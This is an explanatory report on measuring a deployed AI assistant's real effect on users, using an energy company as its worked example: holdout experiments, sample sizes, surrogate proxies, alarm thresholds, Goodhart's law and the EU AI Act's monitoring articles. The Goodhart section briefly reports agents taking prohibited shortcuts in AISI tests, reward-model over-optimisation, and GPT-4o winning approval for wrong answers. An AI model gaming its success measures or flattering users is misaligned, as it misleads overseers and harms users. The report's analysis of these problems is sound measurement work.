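Health-care researchers have argued for decades about whether to judge care by what clinicians do (process) or by what happens to patients (outcome), a distinction the physician Avedis Donabedian set out in 1966. Output indicators are a kind of process measure. Agweyu and colleagues cite Donabedian in suggesting that better diagnoses and treatment plans may eventually improve patients' health. They consider it an open question which outcome a trial should use for a tool that assists with almost every kind of illness.

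One argument for process measures is that they are more sensitive, because only some errors lead to a bad outcome:

change in outcome rate = change in error rate × extra risk from each error

In the 2025 study, the tool prevented treatment errors in about 7.2 of every 100 visits. If we assume that each error raises a patient's chance of still feeling unwell by three percentage points, the tool would lower the share of patients who feel unwell by 7.2% × 3%, or about 0.2 percentage points, from 4.3% to 4.1%. Researchers would need to review about 1,500 visits to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in errors, but they would need to follow about 270,000 patients to have the same chance of detecting the change in outcomes. They would need even more patients if those who see the same clinician tend to have similar results.

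The real estimates are of the same order of magnitude. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospitalisation and death would require more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, puts the number at about 139,000 in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. Few operators could follow that many people, and those that could might have replaced the model before the results arrived.

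Process measures are also easier to attribute to the person or system being measured. A clinician controls which drug to prescribe, but not whether the patient can afford it or remembers to take it. The energy company learns little about its assistant if more customers fall into debt after a price rise. But if the assistant quotes wrong prices more often, the fault lies in the system, and staff can trace it to a document or a prompt.

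These advantages are useful only if a better process causes a better outcome. Where that link is well established, an operator should act on the process measure without waiting for harm. For example, the company doesn't need a trial to learn that an assistant should tell people with a gas leak to leave the house. The link is much weaker for the completeness of a note or the politeness of a reply. In the mathematics experiment, the practice scores were sensitive, quick to collect and easy to attribute to the chatbot, but they suggested the opposite of its effect on learning, and a larger sample would only have made the school more confident in the wrong conclusion.

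The link can also weaken when a tool directly affects the process being measured. In GPT-4.1's ratings of the Kenyan records, there were 22% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, compared with 13% fewer in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model would rate well, because one was checking their notes during the visit.

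The energy company can reduce this risk by measuring something closer to the outcome than the accuracy of replies. The share of overcharged customers who send a valid meter reading is almost as quick to compute, and it reflects whether they understood and followed the instructions. The share whose bills the company corrects within a month takes longer to measure, but it would also reveal the backlog in the billing team.

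## How can an operator measure its effect on users?

A system's effect on users is the difference between what happened to them and what would have happened without it. An outcome rate, such as the share of bills corrected within a month, measures only what happened. Nobody can observe how the same users would have fared without the system, so the operator needs a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who do not get it.

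Suppose the energy company, again with illustrative figures, assigns customers at random when they open its help page. Most see the assistant, and the rest, the holdout, see only the old help articles and a phone number. With the assistant, 50.4% solve their problem without help from staff, as in the resolution-rate example, compared with 48% in the holdout. The effect is 2.4 percentage points, so of every 50,400 problems the company might credit to the assistant, customers would have solved 48,000 without it. The company should also compare the share of problems solved by any route, since customers may not mind whether a chatbot or a person helps them.

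Control groups in trials often improve a lot too. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people who had used a chatbot scored 9.8 points lower on a distress scale a month later, but the control group also improved, by 7.3 points. The estimated effect of the chatbot was 2.6 points, so a survey of its users alone would have made the effect look nearly four times as large.

### How many users a comparison needs

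A common rule gives the number of users needed in each of two equal groups:

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the outcome rate and d is the smallest difference the operator wants to detect. For a rate near 50% and a difference of two percentage points, n is 16 × 0.25 / 0.02², or 10,000 per group. Detecting a difference of one percentage point takes 40,000 per group, because halving the difference quadruples n.

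The 16 comes from two conventions, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d. The standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2p(1 − p)/n). An observed difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of that, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives 15.7p(1 − p)/d², and statisticians round the 15.7 up to 16. With 10,000 customers in each group, the company's estimate of 2.4 points would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

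Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give an example of a test with too few users. A website about experiments reported that 3 of 82 visitors responded to an old page and 12 of 75 to a new one, a statistically significant increase of 337%. Kohavi and his coauthors do not believe the result, because detecting a 10% relative improvement would have taken about 41,600 visitors per group. The test had only a 3% chance of detecting an improvement of that size. When tests are this small, many significant results are false alarms, and the genuine ones usually exaggerate the effect.

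The comparison has to include everyone in each group, whether or not they used the system. Customers who choose to use an assistant may have easier problems than those who ignore it, so comparing only those who used it with the whole holdout would bring back the bias that random assignment removed. Including everyone makes the measured effect smaller. If half the group uses the assistant and it improves their average result by two points, the whole group's average rises by only one point.

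### Staged rollouts and long-term holdouts

Most operators already release changes to a few users first, and they can turn this into an experiment at little extra cost. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe four stages used at LinkedIn:

| Stage | Share of users with the change | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | Small, such as 5% | Catch serious faults before they reach many people |
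| Measurement | 50%, for at least a week | Estimate the effect as precisely as possible |
| Later steps (optional) | For example 75%, for a day or less | Check that the servers can cope |
| Long-term holdout (optional) | About 95%, usually for over a month | See whether the effect lasts |

Teams at LinkedIn often kept a change at 5% of users while they waited for a significant result, which is slow and can do more harm than a shorter test on more users. A change that cuts revenue by 1% loses more money over two weeks at 10% of users than over two days at 50%, and only the larger test is likely to detect the loss.

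An uneven split gives a less precise estimate because its variance is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of users with the change. With a 5% holdout, the variance is about five times as large as with an even split of the same number of users. To match the precision of two groups of 10,000, the energy company would need about 105,000 customers, with 5,300 of them in the holdout. If the company can read the outcome from its records, 105,000 customers is little more than a week's traffic.

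An operator can measure the effect of changing an assistant by comparing two versions, but it needs a group with no assistant to measure the effect of having one. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes an experiment that makes both comparisons. The experiment ran on 100 websites for 153 days and randomly assigned each visitor a specialised sales agent, an agent built on a leading general model, or no agent. The comparison with no agent uses revenue per visitor. The comparison between the agents uses purchases and similar actions, counting only visitors who engaged with an agent. This restriction is reasonable because both agents had the same chat window and opening greeting, so similar people should have engaged with each. It is impossible in the comparison with no agent, because visitors in that group had nothing to engage with.

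Many experiments end too soon to show lasting effects. In the study by Ni and colleagues, Alibaba gave the assistant to all its agents the day after the four-week trial ended, which left no comparison group. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports that Alibaba did the same after a 17-day trial with 647 workers in which an AI agent handled chats under human supervision. Facebook, by contrast, has kept a random group of users free of adverts for nine years. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) used this group to compare 53,083 people with and without adverts, and found no significant difference in how much they benefited from the service.

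A long holdout is useful only if somebody has decided what to learn from it. Xu and colleagues say that most of LinkedIn's ended without any learning. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a workshop of 26 experts, points out another limitation: the system changes while the holdout runs, so the experiment measures the combined effect of a series of updates. If the energy company replaces its model three times in a year, a year-long holdout will show whether the assistant helped, but not which model was responsible.

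When everyone already has a system, researchers can ask some people to stop using it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) found that participants who had given up AI were still less lonely and used AI less two weeks after the experiment ended. Differences in how competent and autonomous they felt appeared only in that later survey, so a study that stopped measuring when the experiment ended would have missed them. However, giving up a familiar tool may affect people differently from never having had it.

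### When users affect one another

Randomly assigning individuals gives a biased estimate of the effect if treating one person changes the outcome for another. For example, if people compete for the company's limited engineer visits, the assistant looks better than it is. The effect looks smaller than it is if people pass on what they learn, as clinicians may have done in the AI Consult trial.

The remedy is to randomise whole groups that have little contact with one another, such as clinics, regions or teams. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) notes that this requires several groups in each arm of the trial. With only one clinic in each arm, an operator could not separate the tool's effect from other differences between the clinics.

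Randomising groups also costs precision, because people in the same group tend to have similar outcomes:

effective sample = number of people / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of people in each group and r is the correlation between outcomes within a group. Suppose the company randomises 40 regions with 500 customers each. Even if r is only 0.01, the 20,000 customers provide as much information as about 3,300 independent ones. Adding customers to the same 40 regions could never raise that above 4,000, so the company would need more regions to exceed that limit.

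*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes several other designs. In a crossover trial, each person works both with and without the system, in random order. This needs fewer people but is risky if they carry a habit or skill from one period into the next. In a stepped-wedge trial, groups receive the system in random order until all of them have it. This suits an operator that can't train every team at once, though the operator has to separate the system's effect from changes over time. Testing everyone first without AI and then with it is weaker, since people may do better the second time just from practice.

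### Finding out what happened later

An experiment still needs an outcome to compare. The operator can ask people what happened or look for evidence in later records, and each has costs:

| Method | Money | Delay | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up survey | At £4 per completed call, £80,000 for 10,000 answers in each group | Weeks or months after the conversation | Customers disclose more about their lives, but can decline |
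| Link to later records | Mostly the initial programming | Until the next bill, or a year for lasting debt | The company joins conversations to payment histories, perhaps without customers noticing |
| Long-term holdout, in addition to either | Any benefit the holdout misses, and upkeep of the old service | As long as the outcome takes to appear | Little extra data beyond a record of who was in which group |

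Long follow-ups are also slow. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) paid chatbot users $4 for a first survey and $10 for a second, about a year later on average. Data collection ran from September 2024 to May 2026, long enough for an operator to replace its model several times.

Records don't depend on people answering, but they cover only what an organisation already stores. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* warns that the data already available often determine which outcome researchers choose, and asks them to explain how that outcome relates to people's welfare. The energy company's accounts show that a customer paid off her debt, but not whether she borrowed from her sister or stopped heating her bedroom. To limit the intrusion, the company could join the records under a random code instead of a name, keep only the fields it needs, and delete the link once the analysis is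 finished.

#### Correcting for people who do not answer

Suppose the company surveys 1,000 customers, 700 with simple requests and 300 in debt. Half of the first group answer, and 60% of them say their problem was solved. A fifth of the customers in debt answer, and 30% of them say the same. Among everyone who answered, the rate is 228 out of 410, or 56%. Weighting each group's rate by its share of the 1,000 customers surveyed gives 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30%, or 51%.

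This correction assumes that, within each type of request, people who answer resemble people who don't. The company can check this by picking 100 people at random from those who didn't answer and trying much harder to reach them, with repeated calls or a payment. If their results differ from those of the people who answered at first, the company should weight the new results to represent everyone who didn't answer at first.

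A survey is especially misleading when different kinds of users respond in each experimental group. If the assistant and the old service each solve half of all problems, the true effect is zero. But if 60% of satisfied assistant users answer and only 40% of dissatisfied ones do, while response in the holdout doesn't depend on satisfaction, the survey will show 60% satisfaction with the assistant and 50% with the old service. The company should therefore compare who answered in each group before comparing their answers.

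Dropout also makes it hard to tell whether an effect fades. In the breakup trial, the chatbot's advantage was smaller after a month than after a week, but only 173 people answered the later survey. Among the 150 who answered both surveys, the change from the first to the second did not differ significantly between the groups, so it is unclear whether the effect weakened.

### When withholding a system is unethical

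Withholding the system from some customers is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether it helps, which is true of most new assistants. Giving an untested system to everyone also exposes people to risk and makes any harm harder to notice. Customers in the holdout should keep the ordinary service, and the company should decide in advance what result would end the experiment early.

The company should not withhold a well-established protection to measure its effect, for example by hiding the gas emergency number from a random 5% of customers. It should also not withhold the service from people who have no adequate alternative, such as a deaf customer who can't use the phone line, and should accept that the result will not apply to them. In these cases it can still compare two versions that both include the protection, or use a stepped-wedge trial if it can't serve everyone at once.

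### Predicting a slow outcome from fast ones

If the outcome takes a year, an operator may want to predict it from what it can see in the first month. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a method that combines several early measurements, called surrogates, into one forecast. The energy company would apply it in three steps:

1. From earlier customers, estimate how early events, such as setting up a payment plan and making the first payment, relate to being free of debt a year later.
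2. Use that relation to predict the outcome for each customer in the new experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the holdout from the average in the group with the change.

The simplest version uses one surrogate, such as whether a customer has a payment plan. Suppose 70% of earlier customers with a plan were free of debt after a year, compared with 40% of those without one. If a change raises the share of customers with a plan by five percentage points, the predicted share who are free of debt after a year rises by 5% × 30 points, or 1.5 points.

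The forecast is correct only under three assumptions. The groups must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The surrogates must capture the whole effect, so that once the company knows a customer's early results, also knowing her group would not improve its prediction of her outcome. The relation between early results and the outcome must be the same in the old data as in the experiment.

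Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, where researchers had followed participants for nine years. Training raised the average employment rate over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points. An index built from the first six quarters, using data from three other places, predicted 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the early gains faded. But an index built from only the first quarter predicted 1.1 points, so a surrogate index can also be badly wrong if it covers too short a period.

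The second assumption often fails because people differ in ways that nobody measured. Organised customers may be more likely both to set up a plan and to clear their debts, in which case the 30-point gap overstates a plan's effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such unmeasured differences can make an index overestimate long-term effects, even when the early measurements capture everything the change does.

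#### How a better proxy can mean a worse outcome

Suppose the company updates the assistant so that it sets up payment plans without first asking what the customer can afford. This is quicker, so more customers finish, but some of the instalments are too high:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in debt | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Set up a plan | 400 | 600 |
| With a plan, free of debt a year later | 280 (70%) | 300 (50%) |
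| Without a plan, free of debt a year later | 240 (40%) | 160 (40%) |
| All customers free of debt a year later | 520 (52%) | 460 (46%) |

The index predicts that 600 × 70% + 400 × 40%, or 580 customers, will be free of debt, an improvement of six points, but the actual rate falls by six points. Customers with a plan still do better than those without one after the update, so checking that the proxy correlates with the outcome would not reveal the problem. The update affected the outcome by changing the size of the instalments, which the proxy doesn't capture.

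Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that regulators approved because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug increased cardiac deaths.

### How well proxies have worked online

An operator can check a proxy by testing whether it would have led to the same decisions in past experiments that ran long enough to show the real outcome. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, using 200 Netflix experiments that compared 1,098 versions of its personalisation algorithms with a control. They used the first 14 days of a measurement to predict the result for the same measurement at 63 days.

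The forecast and the 63-day result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But about 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right 79% of the time. Of the changes forecast to be beneficial, 79% had a significant benefit at 63 days, and the forecast identified 65% of all the changes that did. No change forecast to be beneficial turned out to be significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that missing about a third of the good changes is acceptable because Netflix could run up to four times as many experiments if each lasted two weeks. The 63-day average includes the 14 days of data used for the forecast, which makes it easier to predict.

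The experts at the 2026 workshop came from 15 online platforms and four universities. They mostly agreed that an effect rarely changes from positive to negative over time, and that the early value of the outcome itself is often hard to beat as a proxy. The size of an effect changes more often. Sigerson and colleagues list several cases from published and internal company research:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
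|---|---|---|
| Pinterest added notification badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher than in the control group after a year |
| Facebook switched off filters against clickbait and pages full of adverts | Views up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdout after three months |

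The last three cases all involve the quality of what users see, which an operator also changes when it makes a chatbot less flattering or more willing to correct people. A two-week test of such a change could favour the worse version. Sigerson and colleagues think chatbots may have a similar problem, but their evidence comes from social media, streaming, search and similar services. They say systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time is scarce, and companies tend to stop experiments with very good or very bad results early, so the experiments that run for a long time are not typical.

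Most of these studies predict later use or revenue, which may be only weakly related to whether users are better off. A proxy that reliably predicts how often customers will use the energy company's assistant next year could still provide no information about their debts.

#### Validating a proxy across many experiments

An operator that has run many long experiments can also use them to choose a proxy. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past experiments to compare rules for deciding which changes to launch. Netflix then adopted a new metric, which it has since computed for 257 experiments. It picked past experiments that resembled the ones it wanted to judge. The resemblance matters because a proxy that works for changes to recommendations may fail for changes to notifications.

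Chance can make a useless proxy look good. If the group that receives a change happens to contain more active customers, both its early use and its later use will be higher, even if the change did nothing. Across many experiments, these chance differences create a correlation between effects on the proxy and effects on the outcome. One solution is to split each experiment's customers randomly in two and measure the effect on the proxy in one half and on the outcome in the other, because chance differences, unlike real effects, will not recur across the halves.

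A validated proxy can stop working once teams try to raise it. One workshop participant gave the example of use on day 7, which might predict use on day 60. A team could raise day-7 use by notifying everyone every seven days, without making anyone more likely to stay. Proxies are also harder to use for decisions than for forecasts. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that a surrogate index matched the effect on 18-month revenue after the first month, but that targeting customers by their revenue in the first one to six months did no detectably better than the existing approach.

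The energy company probably has no long experiments. It could start with one that measures a single outcome, such as debt after a year, and use it to test the proxy it relies on most. One experiment can show that a proxy fails, but not that it works in general.

### Why teams fail to capture outcomes

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups about monitoring live systems, held with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Participants in four groups tracked outcomes such as sales, customer satisfaction or prevented losses. Participants in four groups, some of them the same, said organisational obstacles made this difficult. The sample is small and most of the examples concern predictive models rather than chatbots, so the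 study is better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how common they are.

Teams that watched business results while introducing a new model had trouble attributing changes to it, because the rest of the system and the market kept changing too, and the model's effect was small. A participant from an online retailer said it was hard to connect a change in a model to business figures "only observed all the way at the end". Random assignment solves this problem in principle, because outside changes affect both groups.

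Acting on a prediction can also hide whether it was right. If the energy company phones every customer whom a model expects to fall into debt, and most of them stay out of debt, either the calls worked or the model was wrong. Teams in two sessions dealt with this by not acting on predictions for a small share of traffic. Teams in two other sessions said that regulation or business risk prevented them from withholding action. In one of those two sessions, the team instead asked affected customers whether the intervention had been appropriate. This allows the team to act on every prediction, but it relies on customers knowing what would have happened without the intervention.

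Some obstacles were more mundane. A banking team wanted customer feedback but had no way to ask for it inside the product, and in two sessions results arrived too late to be useful. Less experienced teams prioritized building models and tracking their accuracy over large experiments to measure small effects on outcomes. Under the sample-size rule, detecting an improvement of half a percentage point in an outcome near 50% takes 160,000 users in each group.

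## How should an operator choose a set of indicators and act on it?

Few operators can run an experiment of that size for every change, so they base most weekly decisions on cheaper indicators. The energy company could compute a hundred of these from its logs, far more than its staff could act on. It can choose a usable set in five steps:

1. List the decisions it makes about the assistant and the worst failures the assistant could cause.
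2. Propose at least one indicator for each.
3. Test every candidate for validity, reliability, sensitivity to real change, delay, cost and ease of gaming.
4. Give each indicator that passes a role.
5. Fix a threshold, an owner and a response before taking the first measurement.

The company decides each week whether to keep the current version, and each month how many phone staff to employ. Its worst failures include a missed gas leak and a payment plan the customer can't afford. Average reply length is irrelevant to all of these, so the company can drop it even though it's easy to compute.

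### Testing the candidates

An indicator is valid if it moves with the thing it stands for. The company can check this against ground truth or, for an outcome that takes a long time to appear, against past experiments. An indicator is reliable if measuring the same conversations twice gives nearly the same result. The company can test sensitivity by replaying a version with a known fault and seeing whether the number changes. It can test for gaming by asking how a team might improve the number without helping customers.

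The table applies the tests to three candidates for judging whether customers get their billing problems solved:

| Test | Conversations that end without staff | Share of ratings that are thumbs-up | Overcharged customers whose bill is corrected within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Weak, since it includes people who gave up | Weak, since people like agreement | Strong |
| Reliability | High | Varies with who leaves a rating | High if billing records are accurate |
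| Sensitivity | Moves when the phone number moves | Shows serious faults quickly | A billing backlog can hide a better assistant |
| Delay | None | None | One month |
| Cost | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Linking chats to billing records |
| Gaming | Make staff harder to reach | Ask only happy customers to rate | Record disputed bills as corrected |

The third candidate is the best measure of success despite the delay. The company might keep thumbs ratings as an early sign of trouble, but it should not reward anyone for raising them.

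### Roles, owners and responses

A target is an indicator the company is trying to improve. A guardrail is one that must not get worse in the meantime. A diagnostic helps staff find the cause of a problem, but they don't use it alone to decide whether a version stays in use.

An operator should state the largest decline it would accept in a guardrail and launch only if the confidence interval rules out anything worse. Teams often check only that there is no statistically significant decline, but small samples rarely show one. Suppose staff find wrong prices in 4 of 400 conversations with the old version and 10 of 400 with the new one. The rate has more than doubled, but the difference is not significant. If the operator would accept a rise of at most one percentage point, the new version would have to wait for more data, because the interval runs from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 3.3.

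Each threshold also needs a person with the authority to act on it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. It recommends that they name the reviewer, specify what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and where the problem goes next, and record what happened.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar matrix of responsibilities, covering everyone from managers to the people a system affects, in a method for outside assessors. The researchers tried the method on a document-tagging tool and a housing allocation tool, and interviewed six experts about it. The results were encouraging, but the researchers did not test whether clearer responsibilities lead to better outcomes.

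### Setting a threshold from costs

Suppose staff check 400 random tariff conversations a week. Normally 1% contain a wrong price, so staff find about four. A serious fault, such as a broken document search, raises the rate to 3%, or about twelve. Both counts vary by chance, so any threshold will cause some false alarms and miss some faults. The company can choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost:

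expected weekly cost = chance of no fault × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm + chance of a fault × miss rate × cost of a missed fault

Assume that a fault is present in one week out of 20, a false alarm wastes £1,000 of staff time, and a missed fault costs £10,000 in refunds and phone calls.

| Wrong prices that trigger an alarm | False alarms in normal weeks | Faults missed | Expected weekly cost |
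|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 21.4% | 1.9% | £213 |
| 7 or more | 11.0% | 4.4% | £126 |
| 8 or more | 5.0% | 8.6% | £91 |
| 9 or more | 2.1% | 15.1% | £95 |
| 10 or more | 0.8% | 23.8% | £127 |

Eight is the cheapest threshold, even though about half of its alarms would be false. If a missed fault cost £100,000, the cheapest would be six. If faults occurred in only one week out of 100, it would be ten.

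*A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) distinguishes between estimating probabilities, a statistical problem, and setting a threshold, a decision. At the energy company, analysts can estimate how often each threshold would fail, but the managers who pay for refunds and staff should supply the costs. Using a textbook's conventional 5% false-alarm rate amounts to guessing those costs.

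### Too many alarms

A 5% weekly false-alarm rate is tolerable for one indicator. If the company watches 20 independent indicators, its chance of at least one false alarm each week is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, the same as for the 20 comparisons between groups. It should expect about 52 false alarms a year. Staff who keep investigating false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

Real indicators are not independent. A run of difficult requests can increase wrong answers, repeated questions and thumbs-down ratings at the same time. This dependence usually brings the chance of at least one false alarm below 64%, but several false alarms may occur together and look like strong evidence of a fault.

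One remedy is a stricter threshold, as with comparisons between groups. A false-alarm rate of 0.26% for each of the 20 indicators would reduce the overall chance of at least one false alarm to 5%. For wrong prices, the company would have to wait for 11 cases instead of eight, and it would miss 34% of serious faults instead of 9%.

Checking a second sample works better than using the stricter threshold. When staff find eight or more wrong prices, they read another 400 conversations from the same week and act only if they again find eight or more. In a normal week, the chance of two alarms is 5% × 5%, or 0.25%. The company would miss about 16% of serious faults, half as many as with the stricter threshold. It would need the second sample in only about one week in 11.

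The company can also let fewer indicators raise alarms. If five guardrails can raise them, and staff consult the diagnostics only after an alarm, the chance of a false alarm in a given week is 23% before any second sample is taken.

### Error budgets

Software engineers can set a reliability target for a service and treat the permitted shortfall as an error budget. A service that should be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. While budget remains, developers can release new features. Once they have used it up, they work on reliability until the service recovers. Developers and the people responsible for reliability agree on the target in advance, so they don't have to argue about each failure or negotiate during an outage.

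This works reasonably well for common, reversible faults. Suppose the assistant handles 20,000 tariff conversations a week and the company permits wrong prices in 2% of them, or 1,600 over four weeks. The assistant normally gives wrong prices in 1% of conversations, which uses half the budget. If a faulty update raises the rate to 10%, the four-week budget runs out in less than six days.

An error budget is a poor fit for serious harm. If the company allowed itself ten mishandled gas leaks a month and had only two, that would not justify risking eight more on a new feature. A budget also counts every failure equally, as plain prevalence does. Harmful replies are also harder to measure than a website's downtime because many go unnoticed, so the company could exceed its budget without knowing.

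The errors that the budget permits can also all fall on one group. Suppose a tenth of the tariff conversations are not in English, and all 400 permitted errors in a week occur in those 2,000 conversations. The company would meet its 2% target while giving wrong prices in 20% of the non-English conversations. It therefore needs a separate limit for each group to detect unequal service, and it should respond to every severe failure it finds.

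### One criterion or several

Experts disagree about whether an operator should combine its indicators. Ronny Kohavi and his coauthors favour a single weighted criterion, like the one they describe at Bing. Without one, a team whose experiment raises revenue but lowers return visits can pick whichever result it likes. Agreeing on the weights beforehand makes the trade-off explicit and lets hundreds of teams decide consistently. If nobody can agree on weights, Kohavi, Tang and Xu suggest launching changes that improve at least one key measurement and worsen none, which leaves only the mixed results to debate.

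*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) argues for keeping several indicators separate, adding qualitative accounts and involving the people the system affects. One number is easier to game than several that measure different things, and an average can hide a serious harm.

Using several indicators also creates problems. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) responds to this proposal by pointing out that indicators of the same risk can conflict, that choosing even one suitable indicator is hard, and that people without expertise struggle to interpret the results. It also cites research suggesting that people may interpret a fairness measurement differently depending on whether they identify with the group in question.

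The energy company's choice depends on whether it is willing to trade one result for another. Suppose a new version leads to 20 more corrected bills a week and one more mishandled gas leak. Under a single criterion, the company would launch it if a mishandled leak counted for less than 20 corrected bills. Most people would reject that trade at almost any weight. If the version instead led to 20 more corrected bills and 30 more unnecessary handovers to staff, the company would need a weight, which it could estimate from the cost of each. A reasonable compromise is to set one target, which may combine results the company is willing to trade, and separate guardrails for those it is not. Kohavi and his coauthors also use guardrails, so the practical disagreement is smaller than it first appears.

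### Goodhart's law

Any set of indicators may become less informative once people try to improve the numbers. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind it, each of which needs a different remedy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes all four.

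**Regressional** failure occurs because a proxy never matches the goal perfectly, so choosing the highest score partly selects for luck. Suppose the company tests ten prompts that are all 90% accurate, using 400 conversations for each. The best will score about 92.3% on average, but its accuracy in use will still be 90%. This is the easiest kind of failure to fix, because the company can test the winning prompt on new conversations.

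**Extremal.** The relation between proxy and goal holds in the ordinary range but fails outside it. Customers may solve more problems when replies shrink from 300 words to 150, but at 20 words the assistant would have to omit the instructions for sending a meter reading. *Embedded Agency* notes that this failure is harder to anticipate because the change in behaviour can be abrupt. The company should shorten replies in small steps and check the outcome after each.

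A **causal** failure can occur when a proxy and goal move together only because something else affects both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a model that scores answers may learn to favour length. Selecting for its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Only an experiment that changes the proxy and measures the goal can reliably reveal this problem.

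**Adversarial.** Someone manipulates the measurement. A team might hide the phone number to raise its resolution rate, or a vendor might define "resolved" generously. The 2022 paper described its own models as too weak to do this deliberately but said later ones might. Agents have since taken prohibited shortcuts in AISI's tests, so an operator should keep an agent's success measure, and the records behind it, outside the agent's control.

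These mechanisms can make further optimisation of a measure useless or even harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these cases weak and strong, and prove that which one occurs depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. Harm is more likely when the distribution has a long tail, so that very large gaps are rare but not negligible, because strong optimisation can select those cases. An operator seldom knows the shape of the tail, but it can still be more cautious with a measure such as user approval than with a price it can look up, because approval can be high when an answer is badly wrong, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

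#### When to retire an indicator

The company should retire an indicator if it was meant to inform a decision the company no longer makes, or if a new comparison shows that it no longer tracks the outcome. Tests that every version of the system now passes should also be replaced. The company should check each target at least once a year, because people have been trying to raise it. It can also keep a second measure of the outcome the target is meant to track, and not tie bonuses to that measure. If the target rises but the second measure doesn't, the company should suspect gaming.

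An operator should not remove a guardrail just because it never raises an alarm. The gas leak indicator might raise no alarms only because its classifier has failed, so the company should test it with invented reports before considering removal. When the company replaces an indicator, it should run the old and new versions together for a few weeks, as it would when replacing a judge model.

### What the law requires

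As of December 2026, the most detailed legal duty to monitor AI systems after release is Article 72 of the EU's AI Act. It would matter to the energy company only if the company served customers in the EU. The article covers providers of high-risk systems. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

The current text of *Article 72*, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires these providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks. The data must let them evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and risk management. They must also include a monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation. The article does not prescribe indicators or thresholds.

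The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. The Commission had been due to impose a common template for monitoring plans, but now has to publish only guidance with a voluntary template. The amendments also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems:

| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including Article 72 |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
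| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and access to essential services |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I |

Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, therefore lists the monitoring duty as in force since August 2026. The duty probably has little effect before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the requirements that providers must monitor against, do not apply until then. A high-risk system already in use when its rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

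Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard, on quality management. A provider that follows such standards is presumed to comply, so the delay leaves companies with little published guidance they can use to show compliance.

Deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, will have duties from the same dates. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, they must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and retain the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must report serious incidents immediately.

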